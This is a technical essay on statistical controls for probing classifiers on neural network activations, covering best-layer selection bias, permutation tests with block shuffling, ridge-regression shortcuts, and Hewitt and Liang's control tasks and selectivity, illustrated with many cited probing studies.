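*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) contains a clear example of the gap between an average null score and the best one. The researchers took 500 questions from a medical exam, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. They trained probes for correctness on the textbook versions, at every second layer of four models, and evaluated them on each style. For each combination of model and style, they reported the layer with the highest AUROC on the 200 test items.

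When Mishra and colleagues trained the probes on shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488. They cite this collapse to chance as confirmation that their probes read correctness. But their scores on real labels came from the best layer, and the best-layer scores on shuffled labels were higher than 0.488. Across the 16 combinations of model and style, those scores ranged from 0.497 to 0.622 and averaged 0.557. Chance can account for the top value. The four models have 60 probed layers in total, so the four styles produced 240 null scores, and the best of 240 independent null scores on 200 items would be about 0.615.

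Comparing best with best leaves the main result standing and weakens some of the others:

| Style of the test items | Best layer, real labels | Best layer, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.539 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.553 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.558 |
| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.578 |

Each figure is an average over the four models. For textbook prose, the difference is far too large to come from choosing a layer. For clinical notes, the probe appears to be 0.14 above the null when compared with 0.488, but it is only 0.05 above a null score obtained the same way. One shuffled run gives a noisy estimate of the null, so the 0.05 difference might be real, but the study does not establish that it is.

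The choice of layer also affects how well the probes seem to transfer between styles. When Mishra and colleagues used the best layer for each style, the average AUROC dropped by 0.095 from textbook prose to the other three styles. When they chose one layer per model using only its score on the textbook items, the drop was 0.160. Someone who deploys a probe without labelled examples of the new style would face the larger drop.

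Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, had far less data, with 37 photographs of emeralds that an expert had sorted into three clarity grades of 21, nine and seven stones. They trained classifiers on 768-dimensional vectors from four pretrained vision networks and, as a control, on 768 random Gaussian numbers per image. Logistic regression on the random numbers had an accuracy of 56.8%, the same as always guessing the largest class (21/37). The best network by AUROC, which had been trained to classify ordinary photographs, reached 59.5%, or one more emerald classified correctly. The difference in AUROC was much larger, with 0.768 for the network and 0.474 for the random numbers.

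Yet with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the same random numbers had an AUROC of 0.689, which was higher than two of the four pretrained networks and within 0.024 of the best. The study ran four types of classifier on the random numbers, and one high score among four is not very surprising with 37 images, though a single draw does not show how often it would happen. Hackett and colleagues sensibly treat the linear probes as their main evidence.

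The other three scores on noise were all below 0.5, possibly because the researchers used leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on 36 images and tests on the one left out. Removing an image makes its class slightly rarer in the training data, so the classifier is slightly less likely to predict the correct class. If there is nothing else to learn, the scores fall below chance. The review *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* also found leave-one-out estimates unstable and biased.

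Correcting for the number of tests also weakens the emerald results. Hackett and colleagues report 20 p-values, one for each of four classifiers on four networks and one set of hand-designed image measurements. Eight are below 0.05, where chance alone would produce one on average, so there is almost certainly some signal. The smallest is 0.003, which misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. Three results remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, all from the network trained to classify photographs. The evidence for the other three networks is suggestive at best.

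### Choosing on separate data

The simplest protection is to make every choice on data not used for the final score. In the running example, the researcher could pick the layer, token position and penalty by cross-validation within her 400 training statements, then train the chosen probe on all 400 and score it once on the remaining 100. A null probe's final accuracy again averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, however many options she compared. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this plan, comparing 32 layers by cross-validation on the training set before any evaluation.

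The precaution matters more in some cases than in others. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, probed networks that process electrical recordings from the scalp. Picking the layer by its test score rather than its validation score raised the result by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases an intermediate layer appeared to beat the network's final output, but the order reversed when they picked the layer on validation data. Some of this may not be due to chance, because in part of their data the validation and test recordings came from different people, and the best layer for one group need not be the best for another.

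By contrast, *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) reports an inflation of only 0.001 to 0.019. The study probed 12 layers in each of 16 language models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, with 800 examples per task. The difference between the two studies is roughly what one would expect, because larger samples make scores less noisy, and when some layers really are better than others, chance only affects which of the near-best layers is picked. Picking the best layer on the test set is therefore most misleading when samples are small and the signal is weak or absent.

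Researchers can use nested cross-validation when they have too few examples to set aside a fixed test set. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested whether activations at the end of a programming prompt predict whether the model's code will pass its tests. He randomly split 444 tasks 80/20, and repeated this 50 times. In each split, he used five-fold cross-validation on the larger part to jointly choose one of eight layers and one of five penalties, and used the smaller part only for the final score. The average AUROC was 0.881. The most frequently chosen layer was selected in only 16 of the 50 splits, which suggests that the layers were nearly interchangeable.

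Di Cicco gives a 95% interval of ±0.008, but the 50 test sets all come from the same 444 tasks and overlap heavily, so the interval describes only how much the average depends on the random splits. For a new sample of tasks, a standard approximation based on the 178 passes and 266 failures gives about ±0.035. The result is still far from chance, but the wider interval would matter when comparing it with a probe that scored 0.86.

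## What does a permutation test rule out, and how should labels be shuffled?

The chance levels calculated so far depend on how strongly test statements and layers are correlated, which researchers rarely know. A permutation test measures the chance level instead. The researcher shuffles the labels, which breaks any connection between them and the activations, and then reruns her own procedure to find out how well it scores when there is nothing to find. With 500 statements and a probe at each of 32 layers, the steps are:

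1. Run the whole procedure on the real labels and record the best held-out accuracy among the 32 layers.
2. Shuffle the 500 labels among the statements and leave the activations as they are.
3. Repeat every step that uses the labels. Tune the penalty again, train all 32 probes again and record the best held-out accuracy.
4. Go back to step 2 until there are $B$ shuffled scores.
5. Let $b$ be the number of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, and compute

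$$p = \frac{1 + b}{B + 1}$$

Suppose the best layer classifies 63 of the 100 test statements correctly. For a single probe chosen in advance, the p-value would be 0.006. For the best of 32 layers, it would be about 0.18 if the layers' scores were independent, and about 0.04 if every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8. The researcher doesn't need to know how correlated the scores are, because every shuffle uses the same 32 sets of activations. The shuffled scores are therefore correlated across layers in much the same way as chance scores on the real labels would be. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the standard result that the p-value is valid for any function of the data fixed in advance, which includes the maximum score over 32 layers.

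### The added 1

The p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$, where $B$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number that did at least as well as the real labels. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why using $b/B$ instead produces too many false positives. If the null hypothesis is true, the real labelling is one more random labelling, so its score is equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking. The probability that at most $b$ shuffled scores reach it is therefore $(b+1)/(B+1)$. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) describes an equivalent rule, which counts the real labelling as one of the shuffles and then takes the share that did at least as well.

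With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, $b/B$ is at or below the threshold when $b$ is 0 or 1. This happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, almost twice the intended rate. With the added 1, only $b = 0$ meets the threshold, and the rate is 4.8%.

The mistake does more damage in a large search. Phipson and Smyth imagine testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 irrelevant genes would beat all their shuffles by luck, and a p-value of exactly zero stays zero after any correction for multiple tests. A search through 16,384 sparse autoencoder features would produce about 16 such zeros. Adding 1 removes the zeros, but a feature could then pass the Bonferroni threshold only with at least 327,679 shuffles. Recording the best score among all the features in each shuffle takes much less computation. It makes the search a single test, for which 1,000 shuffles are plenty.

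The number of shuffles also sets the smallest p-value a test can give:

| Shuffles | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 200 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 |

A single shuffle of the kind Mishra and colleagues ran can expose a bug, but it can't show that a particular score is better than chance. When a p-value is the smallest that the number of shuffles allows, it is only an upper limit. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of models that screen harmful content, ran 200 shuffles and recommends reading 0.005 as "no null draw reached the observed value". Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, predicted a state-of-mind score for 636 sentences from five kinds of representation. The R² ranged from 0.63 to 0.79, but all five p-values were 0.00498, the minimum for 200 shuffles. These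 p-values are good evidence that each result wasn't just luck, but they can't be used to rank the five representations.

### Repeating every step that used the labels

If a researcher chooses a probe or layer using the real labels and keeps it when she shuffles them, the shuffled scores don't include the advantage she gained from that choice. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) sorted 75 social roles into five levels, from micro to macro, and built a direction in activation space from the contrast between the roles at the two ends. When the researchers kept this direction and shuffled only the levels, they found strong evidence that the levels fall in order along it. The evidence was weaker when they also rebuilt the direction in each of 20,000 shuffles. This is expected because a direction built to separate the two ends will put the levels partly in order even if they are random.

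Steps that don't use the labels, such as putting every dimension on a common scale, can stay fixed across shuffles. *Unread or Unenforced?* also keeps its fitted directions, because it shuffles only the labels of the evaluation data. It compares the best of 64 scores with the real labels to the best of 64 in each shuffle, so the null still includes the search for the best score.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applied the test to a probe with far more dimensions than examples. Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 prompts that asked for something mildly unkind or unsuitable. The model responded to 42 with a clarifying question and to most of the others with an answer. Jalal-Kamali recorded the 8,192-dimensional activation at the last token before the response, at every fourth layer, and trained probes to predict which prompts would get the question. Nested cross-validation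 set the penalty, and the entire procedure was repeated with 200 shuffles of the labels at each layer. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, was 0.63 at layer 0 and peaked at 0.866. From layer 16 onwards, accuracy was higher with the real labels than with any of the 200 shuffles.

These are separate tests at 20 layers, and none uses the maximum score over layers. A Bonferroni correction would require p-values of 0.0025, which no layer could reach with 200 shuffles. The lack of correction hardly matters here, though it would matter a great deal if the peak were 0.63. Chance scores on 100 prompts have a standard deviation of around 0.05, so 0.866 is about seven standard deviations above 0.5, and the scores stay between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

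### Cheap shuffles with ridge probes

Repeating everything is expensive. If the researcher tries five penalties by five-fold cross-validation at each of 32 layers, one run takes more than 800 fits, and 1,000 shuffles take more than 800,000. Ridge regression avoids nearly all of this work. Let the rows of $H$ be the training activations, the rows of $H_{\text{test}}$ the test activations, and $y$ the training labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$. Leaving out the intercept, the predictions for the test statements are

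$$\hat{y}_{\text{test}} = H_{\text{test}}\,(H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top y = M y$$

The matrix $M$ depends on the activations and the penalty but not on the labels, so the researcher can compute it once and multiply it by each shuffled $y$ to get exactly the predictions of a retrained probe. In the running example, $M$ has 100 rows and 400 columns, so retraining and testing a probe takes 40,000 multiplications.

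Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, timed the cross-validated version of this calculation on two sets of 1,000 items with 2,048 dimensions. Building the matrix took 6.5 seconds. Each shuffle then took 1.19 milliseconds, or 2.4 seconds for 2,000 shuffles. Refitting the probe for each of those shuffles would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours.

$M$ changes with the penalty $\lambda$, so a researcher who tunes the penalty can store one matrix for each candidate value and choose among them again in each shuffle. Logistic regression has no such shortcut, because its predictions are not a linear function of the labels.

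### Shuffling in blocks

The p-value calculation assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the shuffled labellings are as probable as the real one. The formal condition is exchangeability, meaning that reordering the observations does not change their joint distribution. Tokens from one document, prompts from one template and recordings from one person usually violate it. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, point out that some shuffles of such data destroy the original pattern of dependence, and they propose using only the shuffles that preserve it.

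Suppose the 500 statements cover 50 cities and the label is whether the city is in Europe, so all ten statements about a city have the same label. With ten unseen cities in the test set, the standard deviation of chance accuracy is again near 16 percentage points, but shuffling the 500 labels freely gives a standard deviation of only 5 points. An accuracy of 65% would have a p-value of about 0.002 with free shuffling, and about 0.17 if the researcher shuffled labels among cities, keeping the same label for all ten statements about a city.

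Free shuffling is even more misleading when the same cities appear in the training and test sets. The probe can then beat chance by memorising cities. Shuffling by city keeps this possibility open, so the shuffled scores are high too. Free shuffling removes it, the shuffled scores fall to 50%, and memorisation looks like knowledge of geography. (Control tasks, which also give random labels to items and not to single examples, measure this memorisation directly.)

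The right scheme depends on where the label varies. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* distinguishes whole-block from within-block exchangeability:

- When all the observations in a block have the same label, the researcher exchanges labels between whole blocks. *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) does this for repeated measurements, shuffling the labels of the subjects and then copying each subject's new label to all of that subject's time points.
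- When a block contains several labels, she can shuffle them within the block. Each document or person then keeps its own proportion of positive examples.

*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) shuffles labels differently. Its probe sorts diagnostic evidence into four classes by how it bears on a causal question, and the items come in groups that share a scenario. In each of 1,000 shuffles, the four classes are randomly renamed within each group, independently of the other groups. Items in a group that shared a label still share one, but a label no longer refers to the same class across groups.

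Block shuffling can also show that a study is too small. With six participants, three in each class, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. A retrained probe scores the same when the two classes swap names, so at least two of the 20 labellings match the real score. The p-value can't fall much below 2/20, or 0.1, however many shuffles the researcher runs.

### An AUROC of 0.67 that chance can explain

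Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, used both schemes on networks pretrained on electrical recordings from the scalp. For seizures, which every patient in the dataset had for only part of the time, Zare shuffled the labels within each patient. For diagnoses, she shuffled them between participants. These are four of the results, with 100 shuffles each and the standard deviation of the shuffled scores after the ± sign:

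| Task | Network | AUROC, real labels | AUROC, shuffled labels | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure | REVE | 0.793 | 0.502 ± 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | REVE | 0.860 | 0.507 ± 0.114 | 0.0099 |
| Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia | REVE | 0.670 | 0.517 ± 0.106 | 0.099 |
| Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.498 ± 0.090 | 0.020 |

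In this task, nine of the 100 shuffles gave an AUROC of at least 0.670. The task had 59 participants, each represented by a single vector of 38,912 numbers. With 1,000 independent test examples, the same AUROC would be highly significant. The formula for independent examples in the previous section gives a standard deviation of 0.075, less than the 0.106 that Zare measured. One likely reason is that the cross-validation folds share most of their training data.

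The BIOT result shows how much the unit of shuffling matters. That probe classified 11,267 four-second windows from the same 59 people. If the windows were independent, chance AUROC would have a standard deviation of about 0.005, and even a score of 0.52 would look convincing. Shuffling the diagnoses between people gave an actual standard deviation of 0.090.

REVE's activations may still contain information about the difference between the two diseases, despite the p-value of 0.099. With so few participants, an AUROC has to reach roughly 0.69 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. REVE scored higher, at 0.767, when the probe classified individual windows, but Zare did not run a permutation test on that version.

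### Shuffling features within a class

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, studied two permutation tests with different null hypotheses. The first shuffles the labels to test whether the classifier has found any real connection between the data and the classes. The second keeps the labels and shuffles each feature's values separately among examples of the same class. Each feature remains as informative about the class as before, but the features no longer vary together within a class. If the classifier does better on the original data than on almost all of these shuffled versions, it must be using the dependence between features.

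A linear probe can use such dependence. For example, if one feature is the label plus noise and another is the same noise alone, subtracting the second from the first recovers the label perfectly, though neither feature does so by itself. If each feature is shuffled separately within classes, the noise in the two no longer matches, and subtraction makes the prediction worse.

The result is hard to interpret for raw activations because rotating the coordinate system could change it. The test makes more sense for features with an identity of their own, such as hand-designed measurements or sparse autoencoder features.

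### What a small p-value leaves open

If a probe beats its shuffled-label baseline, something in the activations is associated with the label, but it could be any confound. Zare trained probes to tell which of two datasets a recording came from, one of them from a Korean hospital. All five networks reached an AUROC of 1.000, while the averages for shuffled labels lay between 0.488 and 0.506. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for that gap, but the two datasets differ in equipment, electrode layout, population and mix of diagnoses, and the result doesn't show which of these the probes detected. A small p-value also doesn't show that pretraining helped. In distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, BIOT scored 0.836 and beat all 100 shuffles, but the same network with random weights scored 0.835.

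Jalal-Kamali checked for a confound in the prompts by training the same kind of probe on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had never produced the responses in question. This probe reached 0.72, so much of the larger model's 0.866 may come from differences in how ambiguous the prompts are, which any competent model can represent. The evidence that the larger model uses the direction is that pushing its activations along that direction raised the share of clarifying questions from 40% to 86%.

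A researcher who suspects a confound can preserve it when shuffling the labels. *Unread or Unenforced?* shuffles labels only among prompts of similar length. If prompts labeled harmful tend to be longer, that remains true after the shuffle, so a probe that only measures length does no better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. This works for confounds that someone has thought of and measured, provided that prompts of similar length don't all have the same label.

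Braun shows that subtracting a confound's score, a simpler approach, can fail to remove the confound's effect. Braun wanted to detect whether a model had trained on a benchmark by testing whether a probe could distinguish the benchmark's items from comparable items the model had not seen. Because the two sets might differ as texts, Braun subtracted the accuracy of a control probe that used only surface features. In simulations without contamination, a permutation test on this difference gave false positives in 3% of cases when the control probe had 96 features and in 99% when it had 1,200. With more features to fit, the control probe detected the surface difference less accurately, so subtracting its score removed too little. Shuffling the labels could not reveal the problem, because it reduced both probes to chance accuracy and the difference between them to about zero.

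Braun's revised test compares layers, so subtracting the same control score from every layer doesn't affect the result. It also subtracts the pattern across layers that appears when the probe separates two groups of unseen items. The test still produced one misleading result on real models. Other researchers had inserted random items from PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, into a model's training data either 7 or 50 times. Of Braun's four tests on these models, only one for the items inserted 7 times was significant (p = 0.0075). The shuffles had held the subtracted pattern fixed, although it was estimated from a random split of the unseen items and varied more between splits than the scores did between shuffles. When Braun added this variation to the null, the p-value rose to 0.0745.

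## What do control tasks and selectivity measure?

A probe can memorise words, just as it could memorise the recurring cities in the previous section. A text of a million words contains perhaps a few tens of thousands of different ones, so nearly every word in a test set also appears in the training set. A probe that has memorised "river" as a noun will also label it correctly in new sentences, and shuffling the labels one by one can't detect this.

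Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a baseline with consistent but meaningless labels. A word type is a distinct word, such as "river", and its tokens are its separate occurrences in the text. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word type in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, drawing common tags more often than rare ones to keep the overall proportions similar. Every token has the tag of its type, so if "river" draws the tag for past-tense verbs, every occurrence of "river" in the training and test data has that tag, whatever the sentence.

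No network can have learned these labels in pretraining, because they are random. A probe can still predict them on held-out sentences, but only by working out which word an activation belongs to and recalling that word's label. It can't do this for words that appear only in the test set. If a share $s$ of the test tokens belongs to types that also occur in training, and $c$ is chance accuracy, the highest control accuracy a probe can expect is

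$$s + (1-s)\,c$$

For example, the ceiling is 96.5% when $s = 0.96$ and $c = 0.13$. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

### Tagging parts of speech with ELMo

The experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word from its spelling, then passes the vectors through two recurrent layers that add information from the surrounding words. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the Penn Treebank, which has 39,832 training sentences of newspaper text. On the first recurrent layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of held-out tokens correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Adding a second hidden layer made little difference.

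The hidden layer added 0.1 points on real tags and more than 21 on arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that even the 0.1-point gain may come from the probe's extra capacity rather than from anything in ELMo. The linear probe also memorised, recalling arbitrary labels for about 70% of tokens. It did not need to learn the whole vocabulary to do so, because a few hundred common words make up more than half of ordinary English text.

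The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The hidden-layer probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, but they often labelled a singular proper noun as plural if it ended in "s", as in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that these probes detected "proper noun" and "looks plural" separately and combined the two signals themselves. If so, the probes would be making a distinction that ELMo's activations don't make.

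Their second task was to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. In "the dog barked", "dog" depends on "barked". The answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences differ in length, so for the control task Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word or the last word. They used a bilinear probe instead of a linear one. It scores word $j$ as the answer for word $i$ by $h_j^\top A\, h_i$, where $A$ is a matrix of trained weights.

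The bilinear probe scored 89.0% on real dependencies and 82.4% on the control. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% and 93.0%, a selectivity of −0.7. On this task the hidden layer improved real accuracy by more than three points, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure. Selectivity can't be compared between the two tasks, because memorising one of three rules per word is easier than memorising one of 45 tags.

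### Making memorisation harder

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting a probe. The table gives real-task accuracy, with selectivity in brackets, for the default settings, for dropout, and for a setting they picked by hand to keep both numbers high. Dropout here sets a random 40% of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step.

| Task and probe | Default | Dropout | Hand-picked |
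|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.1 (29.8) | 97.0 (33.0) |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 (4.5) | 97.5 (4.1) | 97.2 (16.6) |
| Parts of speech, two hidden layers | 97.3 (4.2) | 97.4 (3.4) | 97.2 (15.4) |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 (6.6) | 90.4 (16.7) | 91.0 (7.9) |
| Dependencies, one hidden layer | 92.3 (−0.7) | 93.8 (0.7) | 90.5 (6.2) |
| Dependencies, two hidden layers | 93.9 (1.9) | 94.7 (1.3) | 92.8 (3.0) |

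(The paper's discussion gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the default bilinear probe, but that is the result with dropout.)

For parts of speech, the hand-picked setting makes the probe compress each activation into ten numbers before choosing a tag. Ten numbers are enough to distinguish the tags almost as well as before, but they give the probe much less capacity to identify individual words. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, had little effect on the selectivity of probes with hidden layers, although it improved the linear probe's selectivity and more than doubled the bilinear probe's.

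Reducing the training set to 4,000 or 400 sentences also raised selectivity on parts of speech, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words. On dependencies, it lowered accuracy too much. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked best on dependencies, but only at certain strengths. Stopping training early had little effect on parts of speech and helped the hidden-layer probes somewhat on dependencies.

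These results matter because probes are usually tuned by choosing the penalty that gives the best held-out score. This tuning discourages memorising individual examples, which lowers the held-out score, but not memorising words, which can raise it because the same words appear again in the test set.

### ELMo's two layers and an untrained one

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang compared both layers with a baseline they call Proj0. It passes ELMo's spelling-based word vectors through a recurrent layer with random weights, so the way it combines context is not learned. The control accuracies below are the reported accuracies minus the reported selectivities.

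| Activations | Linear: real | Control | Selectivity | One hidden layer: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

A linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but 5.4 points more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from layer 1 because it is closer to the input, and knowing the word helps a lot in guessing its part of speech. Layer 1 could then have the higher accuracy without representing parts of speech any better. Hewitt's blog post about the work, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, says that the result does not confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question".

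A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1% on Proj0 and 97.0% on layer 2, so accuracy alone shows no benefit from training ELMo's recurrent layers. But control accuracy was lower on layer 2, which shows that word identity is harder to read from that layer. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on layer 2 must get their accuracy from something the layer acquired in training.

This inference is reasonable but indirect, because control accuracy measures how well a probe can attach arbitrary labels to words, not how much it relied on word identity in the real task. Even on layer 2, the hidden-layer probe predicted the arbitrary labels correctly for 88% of tokens. On dependencies, the bilinear probe was also less selective on layer 2 (6.2) than on layer 1 (6.7), although Hewitt and Liang describe layer 2 as more selective for all probes.

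Proj0 also shows why selectivity is not the share of a score that comes from grammar. The linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 on Proj0, whose recurrent layer was never trained. A likely reason is that words with similar spelling or use have similar vectors. A probe that learns to label words ending in "-ly" as adverbs gets hundreds of them right at once, but it has to learn random labels one word at a time. Real labels can therefore be much easier to learn than random ones even if the probe doesn't use context.

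### A control task for statements about cities

The method also works for inputs other than words. In the running example with 50 cities and ten statements about each, the researcher tosses a coin once per city, gives all ten statements about that city the resulting label, and then trains and tests the probe as before. A single assignment of labels gives a noisy result because it uses only 50 tosses, so she should average over several assignments.

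What score to expect depends on what she randomises and on how she splits the data:

| Random labels | Cities in the test set | Expected held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One per statement | Also in the training set | 50% |
| One per city | Also in the training set | Up to nearly 100% |
| One per city | New | 50% |

With a random split, almost every city appears in both the training and test sets. A probe with 4,096 weights can easily memorise 50 arbitrary labels if the city is easy to read from the activation. If the researcher holds out whole cities instead, memorised labels don't help on the test set, and control accuracy falls to chance. Where possible, holding out cities is the simpler protection, because it stops memorisation from raising test accuracy, so she doesn't have to estimate the size of the effect.

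Suppose she keeps the random split and the probe scores 90% on the real labels and 95% on the control, so selectivity is negative. Whether this matters depends on how the real labels are distributed within each city. If nine of the ten statements about each city have the same label, a probe that only recognises cities could reach 90%. If every city has five true and five false statements, recognising the city doesn't help the probe predict the real labels.

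Marks and Tegmark built their dataset of cities to prevent this. Each city appears in one true and one false statement, and they drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country occurs in the true statements, so a statement ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. With a random split, memorising cities would push the score below chance, because if only the true statement about Denver is in the training set, the one in the test set is false. A probe could therefore do very well on a control task with this dataset without its score on the real task being any less trustworthy.

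*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measures both things, what a probe could memorise and what memorising would gain. The researchers copied activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict which copies would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by detecting the position alone. The recurring item here is the position, and the researchers ran two controls:

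- One control gave every position a fixed random label. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the position.
- The other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position kept its true success rate, so a probe could still gain whatever the position really reveals.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836 with real labels, 0.615 in the first control and 0.552 in the second. The probes could recognise positions to some extent, but this would have helped them little. The second control, which is the within-block shuffle described in the previous section with positions as the blocks, gives better evidence against the objection that the probe only reads position.

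### What else changes selectivity

A control task is meant to isolate the probe's contribution, but the score also depends on the activations. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) gave each word a random tag and trained linear probes on GPT-2. With the same probe, control accuracy was 48.75% on the trained network and 35.76% on one with random weights. They also tested a method that trains a prompt instead of a separate classifier. Of the three methods compared, it had the lowest selectivity but also learned the least from the random network. The two baselines therefore lead to different conclusions about which method contributes least to its own accuracy.

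Selectivity also depends on the property being probed. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) tested 25 language models, up to the size of Llama 3.1 8B, with probes for a word's inflection (such as whether a verb is in the past tense) and its lexeme (the base form, such as "walk" for "walked"). Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexemes, although lexeme accuracy in early layers was 80–100%. Li and Subramani attribute the high lexeme accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But almost every word form belongs to a single lexeme, so the real task is close to looking up a word in a list. Selectivity near zero is therefore expected, and is poor evidence that the models lack the information. As in the older ELMo results, linear probes were generally more selective than those with a hidden layer.

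The opposite case is a property that depends little on the word's identity. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two Pythia models at 19 points in training. For the distance between a word and the word it depends on, selectivity was negative at every point. The control was easier than the real task because a probe can identify a token more easily than it can work out the token's place in the sentence. Selectivity rose steadily, so the models were evidently getting better at representing the property even though selectivity stayed negative.

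Wang and colleagues also probed for statistics such as the probability of a word given the previous word. For these tasks, they split the data so that no word pair appeared in both the training and test sets, which prevented the probe from using anything it had memorised. The control R² was negative throughout, so subtracting it from the real score made selectivity higher than the real score. For many of their tasks, control scores barely changed during training, so the selectivity curve was the ordinary score curve shifted up or down. Selectivity is most informative when comparing layers, types of probe or other conditions that differ in how easily words can be memorised.

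Sample size and vocabulary also affect the result. A larger training set for the probe contains more of the words in the test set and repeats each one more often, which raises both the ceiling and the control accuracy. This complicates comparisons between languages. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, found positive selectivity for parts of speech at all layers in five of six languages but not in Igbo, which they connect with the scarcity of related languages in the models' training data. That scarcity may be the reason, but languages also differ in how often word forms recur, which changes control accuracy regardless of what the model has learned.

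For these reasons, no particular value of selectivity counts as high enough, and Hewitt and Liang don't propose one. A selectivity of 26 is much more informative when compared with 4.5 for another probe on the same data than it is alone. An information-theoretic objection to preferring selective probes at all is that a more powerful probe gives a better estimate of how much information the activations contain.

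Finally, some properties have no obvious item to randomise. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. Aduah and Meyer call them inapplicable to sentence-level tasks such as identifying the topic of a news article. They also found no obvious way to assign random labels to names that span several words, and used networks with random weights as the baseline in both cases. The cities example shows that some sentence-level datasets do have a recurring item. If nothing recurs between training and test, a probe has nothing of this kind to memorise and the control is unnecessary. Datasets with loose repetition, such as similar topics, shared phrasing or several articles about one event, are difficult because nobody can draw up a definite list of items.

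### Shuffled labels under the same name

Many papers now use "control task" to mean ordinary label shuffling. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), an early example, probed language models for geography, randomly permuted the targets ten times and called the result a control task. The survey by Barez and colleagues also describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs, without saying that repeated items must keep the same label.

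Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, use a control task to study image generation. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps, and with their sampling method, the initial noise fully determines the image. They trained neural networks as probes to predict the content of the final image from the noise and the intermediate stages. For the control, they permuted the labels separately in the training and test data. The probes fitted 76% of the random training labels on average, but their held-out accuracy was 10.03%, with chance at 10%. Chen and colleagues report a selectivity of 40.47 points, which is the average accuracy on real labels (50.50%) minus the held-out control accuracy.

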